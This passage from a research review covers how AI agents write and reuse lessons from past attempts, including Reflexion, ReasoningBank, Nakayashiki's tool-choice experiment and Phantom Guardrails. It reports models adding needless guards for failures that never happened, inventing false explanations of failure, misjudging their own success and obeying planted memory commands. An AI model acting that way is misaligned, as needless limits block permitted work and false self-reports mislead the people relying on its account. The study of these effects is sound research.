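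The same kind of information also improved ordinary training. When Zou and colleagues gave GRPO 99% of the weight and self-distillation from a successful run 1%, success rose from 85.0% to 95.1% on the household game and from 48.3% to 55.0% on customer-service tasks, but only from 42.9% to 43.9% on a set of phone-app tasks.

Zou and colleagues also checked whether the teacher's objections fell on the steps that a judge model, after reading the runs, had labelled as errors. The trained student tended to perform better when the objections matched those labels more closely. This correlation was positive in all nine combinations of model and task, but ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. The result suggests that directing criticism at mistakes helps, but no rerun confirmed that the labelled steps caused the failures.

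Their comparison of written hints raises a doubt about how much the diagnosis matters. One kind of hint gave a strategy and an analysis of likely mistakes, which a model wrote from a successful run without seeing the student's attempt. Another was a checklist written from a successful run and one of the student's failures. The first kind worked best in six of the nine combinations, so general advice about a task often taught the student more than a checklist based on its own mistakes.

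## Lessons an agent writes after good and bad luck

When an agent stores critiques as text instead of training on them, a false lesson can do harm each time the agent reads it. Lessons are usually hard to test because nobody knows for certain why the attempt failed. Nakayashiki's experiment on tool choice avoids this problem by making sound decisions fail by chance.

### Storing lessons as text

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of the method. An agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model reads the trace and the score and writes a reflection on what to do differently. The agent then retries the task with its last few reflections in the prompt. The agent solved 130 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household.

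One example from Shinn and colleagues shows that a reflection can help even when its diagnosis is wrong. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Both were on the first desk, but the agent picked up the mug, went to the second desk and tried to use the lamp there. It then wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on the first desk. On the next attempt, it went to the first desk, again picked up the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded. The order therefore can't have caused the failure, although Shinn and colleagues present it as the mistake. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location.

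Reflection can also do harm when the agent doesn't know whether it has failed. On fifty hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without reflection and 68% when it wrote its own tests and reflected on the failures. When it reflected without running tests, it solved 52%. Shinn and colleagues think GPT-4 couldn't recognise correct programs and made harmful changes to them.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined stored reflections from ALFWorld runs with GPT-3.5. In 16 tasks the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection, and none of the 121 reflections named the object in the task. For a task about a mug, all 14 reflections were about a tomato. With memory wiped before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try; these had originally taken seven and eight trials. It did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts, yet the paper lists ten of them as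 originally solved in nine trials or fewer. Matching the logs to the wrong tasks could explain both this discrepancy and the missing objects, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Reflexion's lessons apply to another attempt at the same task. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, had agents reuse lessons across tasks:

1. The agent finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the prompt.
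2. After the new attempt, the same model judges whether it succeeded, without a reference answer.
3. After a success, the model explains what worked. After a failure, a different instruction tells it to "reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and how to prevent this in future.
4. The program adds up to three new lessons to the memory and never removes any.

Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash lessons written after earlier attempts raised its success rate on a set of web tasks from 40.5% to 48.8%. On the 187 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. The difference is about six tasks, which is weak evidence that the explanations of failure helped.

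The model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time on these tasks, so it wrote more than a quarter of its lessons under the wrong instruction. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% and found that accuracy within this range made little difference to the agent's success. This suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on explaining the outcome correctly. When a model explains why a successful attempt failed, its diagnosis is false, even if the lesson contains useful details.

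### A failure with no cause in the decision

Nakayashiki invented 256 routine tasks, such as exporting sales records, and gave each one two tools that could do it. A log showed how often each tool had succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent read the log and chose one of the tools. Nakayashiki wrote four versions of each task, so that each tool was chosen once with a success and once with a temporary error.

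A model then read one of these runs and wrote a lesson, using a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instruction for that run's outcome. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the earlier run and one stored note, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting the answers.

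When the better tool fails in this experiment, the correct diagnosis is that the agent chose well and was unlucky. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. If every success rate was equally plausible before the log, the estimate for the next run is

(successes + 1) / (runs + 2),

or 83.9% for the better tool and 60.3% for the other. One more failure lowers the first figure to 83.5%. A writer who blames the choice has therefore built an explanation to fit the result, and no rerun or expert label is needed to establish this. The lesson also contains no evidence about the tools that the reader lacks, so it gives an ideal reader no reason to switch.

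The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after an earlier run with the better one:

| Stored note | Earlier run failed | Earlier run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant fact about the work | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The main comparison, which Nakayashiki had registered in advance, subtracts the effect of hearing about the failure from the effect of hearing about it and reading the matching lesson:

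(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

The paper gives this as +0.112 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.126). The effect is clearly real, but it appeared only when the lesson came with a reported failure. After a reported success, the same lesson led to the worse tool just 0.2% of the time. Readers may have followed the lesson's advice, or they may have given the failure more weight because they read about it twice. A note that recorded the failure without advice would distinguish these explanations, but Nakayashiki didn't include one.

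In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was +0.042 in those tasks, where choosing the worse tool was plainly a mistake, and +0.181 in the others, where a reader could reasonably suspect that the better tool was still faulty. But readers given the irrelevant note had the same grounds for suspicion and almost never switched, so the difference still came from the lesson. Readers given the lesson might have taken it as a sign of experience beyond the log, since they learned from the prompt only that it came from earlier runs.

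Outcome bias also leads people to judge decisions more favorably after a good result, but a lucky success had almost no effect on the models' next choice. After the worse tool succeeded, readers chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. The equivalent comparison was +0.002, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.005. One possible reason is that writers were told to look for something wrong only after a failure. The scripted agent also gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one, so the two situations differ in more than luck.

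### What the models wrote and how they used it

The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used for the main comparison. The effect was +0.031 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.047 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and ranged from +0.105 for Grok 4.7 to +0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max among the other six. Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro together account for about half of the average effect. Each model read only its own lessons, so a model that showed no effect may have written better lessons or been better at ignoring bad ones.

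In one lesson, Grok criticised the sound decision directly, writing that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." According to the log, there were no outages and failures were independent. Grok also advised switching tools after an infrastructure error, and the reader cited the earlier error when it chose the worse tool for the new run. That advice makes sense in the middle of a run that has just failed, but not at the start of a new one.

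A lesson can therefore mislead because its diagnosis is false or because the reader applies reasonable advice in the wrong situation. All three misleading lessons that Nakayashiki prints recommend switching tools after an error, but nobody counted how many misleading lessons do so. Whether a lesson names the worse tool is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Opus named it in 67% of its lessons from chance failures, and readers of its lessons never switched. Grok never named it, but readers of its lessons switched 10.5% of the time.

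Models that resist direct commands can still be misled by their own lessons. Nakayashiki also tested a stored note that told readers to use the worse tool on every run, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok obeyed it four times, yet after a chance failure, both were misled by their own lessons in more than 10% of cases. Testing an agent's memory only with planted commands would have missed the problem in these two models.

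### Asking whether the decision was sound

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a three-sentence note that asked the writer to judge the decision only on what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. These are the rates at which readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models with the largest effects:

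| Model | Original instruction | With the note | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Average of all eleven models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The neutral instruction did better on average, but it combined neutral wording with the option to change nothing, so the improvement could come from either. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral, so developers would need to test a remedy on the model they plan to use.

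The test was easy for both remedies because every failure was temporary and the right lesson was always to keep using the better tool. If a tool had broken permanently, an agent that dismissed the failure as bad luck would keep using it. A fairer test would include some lasting faults and measure whether the agent learns from them. The writer also knew the outcome under both remedies, so the experiment doesn't show what a critic who didn't know the outcome would have written.

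The experiment covers one lesson, read once, in artificial tasks where the reader names a tool but never runs it. In a real agent's memory, false lessons could accumulate, or good ones could outweigh them. The agent may also lack a complete log that contradicts the lesson, which could make the effect larger.

Nakayashiki's models wrote their own lessons, but from scripted earlier runs they had not carried out, which is another reason not to treat 11.6% as a general rate. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared agents whose out-of-date experience came from their own earlier task with agents that read a history written by the researchers. The first group succeeded 46% of the time and the second 88%. Much of the gap arose because the second group copied a step in the written history that checked the result. Without that step, the group's success rate fell to 58%.

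### Correcting failures that never happened

The failures in Nakayashiki's tasks did happen, even though the decision wasn't to blame. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when there is no failure. Five models read records of a simple board game and chose which of four guards, or automatic checks, to put around the playing agent. Every move was legal and labeled as legal, but the prompt called the records "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. One of the guards blocked any "special-rule violation".

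In some games, the agent happened to play the same square more than once, which the rules allowed. The models added the special-rule guard in 15 of 60 runs, with explanations that treated the repeated moves as violations. When the records contained no repeated squares, they added it in none of 60 runs. They also never added it when the prompt said "logged games" and asked which guards the records warranted, or when the prompt stated that the labels covered every rule. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 cases and two models produced none, so 25% is not a typical rate. But the controls are good evidence that an instruction that presupposes failure can lead a model to invent one.

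Neutral wording didn't always keep the needless guard out when the models could add guards over several rounds but never remove them. The prompt showed a perfect score and no longer presupposed failures, yet 11 of 60 runs had the guard after four rounds. Wang and colleagues then required the model to cite a game in which the failure occurred, and a program checked the citation. This kept the needless guard out of all 60 runs, while the two guards that fixed real failures were still added every time.

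ReasoningBank's judge can create the same situation by labelling a successful attempt a failure, because the model must then explain a failure that didn't happen. A program that checks citations could catch such cases if it had a reliable record of the outcome. It would not have caught the false lessons in Nakayashiki's experiment, because the writer could have cited a real failure and still been wrong about its cause.

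### Critiques written with the correct answer

A critic that also has the correct answer might write better lessons. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer training questions, then gave it the correct answers and had it critique its attempts. For each new question, the agent read the five most similar training questions with their critiques, plus a summary of advice drawn from all the critiques.

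The critics sometimes kept their mistaken view even after seeing the correct answer, the opposite of the deference that Yeadon and colleagues found in their physics monitors. Hassell and colleagues therefore made the critic restate the correct answer and judge the attempt before explaining. They report that this greatly reduced the problem, though they didn't test the restatement separately when they compared critique components. The change also makes the critic build its explanation around a known answer, as in STaR, which can stop it from contradicting the answer without making the explanation true.

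The critiques did help later performance. Across six models and seven datasets, accuracy with the critiques was 8.1 percentage points higher than with no memory and 4.6 points higher than when the agent read similar questions with only their correct answers. Accuracy was higher with the critiques than with the answers alone in 32 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset.

This gain doesn't show that the explanations were correct. In four of the datasets, the agent predicted which of two games, books, anime titles or films a user would prefer. The critic could see from the correct answer which one was in the user's history, but not why, so it had to guess the reason. Critiques still added about 4.5 points over the answers alone on these datasets, almost the same as the 4.8 points on the other three. Some of the guesses probably matched the user's real tastes, but nobody checked whether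 they did.

Some of the gain elsewhere came from shorter reasoning. On questions about ordering items, gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens 60% of the time when it read only correct answers and 35% of the time when it also read critiques. On medical statements from PubMed, where one question rarely helps with another, critiques made almost no difference on average compared with no memory.

General lessons were also less useful than explanations of particular cases. Hassell and colleagues tested three models with only the explanation, only the general lesson, or both. The general lesson alone worked best in one of 21 combinations of model and dataset. This is a reason for caution about memories that keep only general advice, although the agents in this test could also see the original questions.

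Hassell and colleagues measured how readily models follow critiques by giving the critic a false answer to the question. GPT-5 got 81.6% of the ordering questions right unaided and 100% with a critique based on the correct answer, but only 26% with one based on a false answer. These critiques stated the answer outright, so a lesson from a different question would probably mislead less often. Even so, the critiques based on false answers led GPT-5 to miss many questions it could solve by itself.
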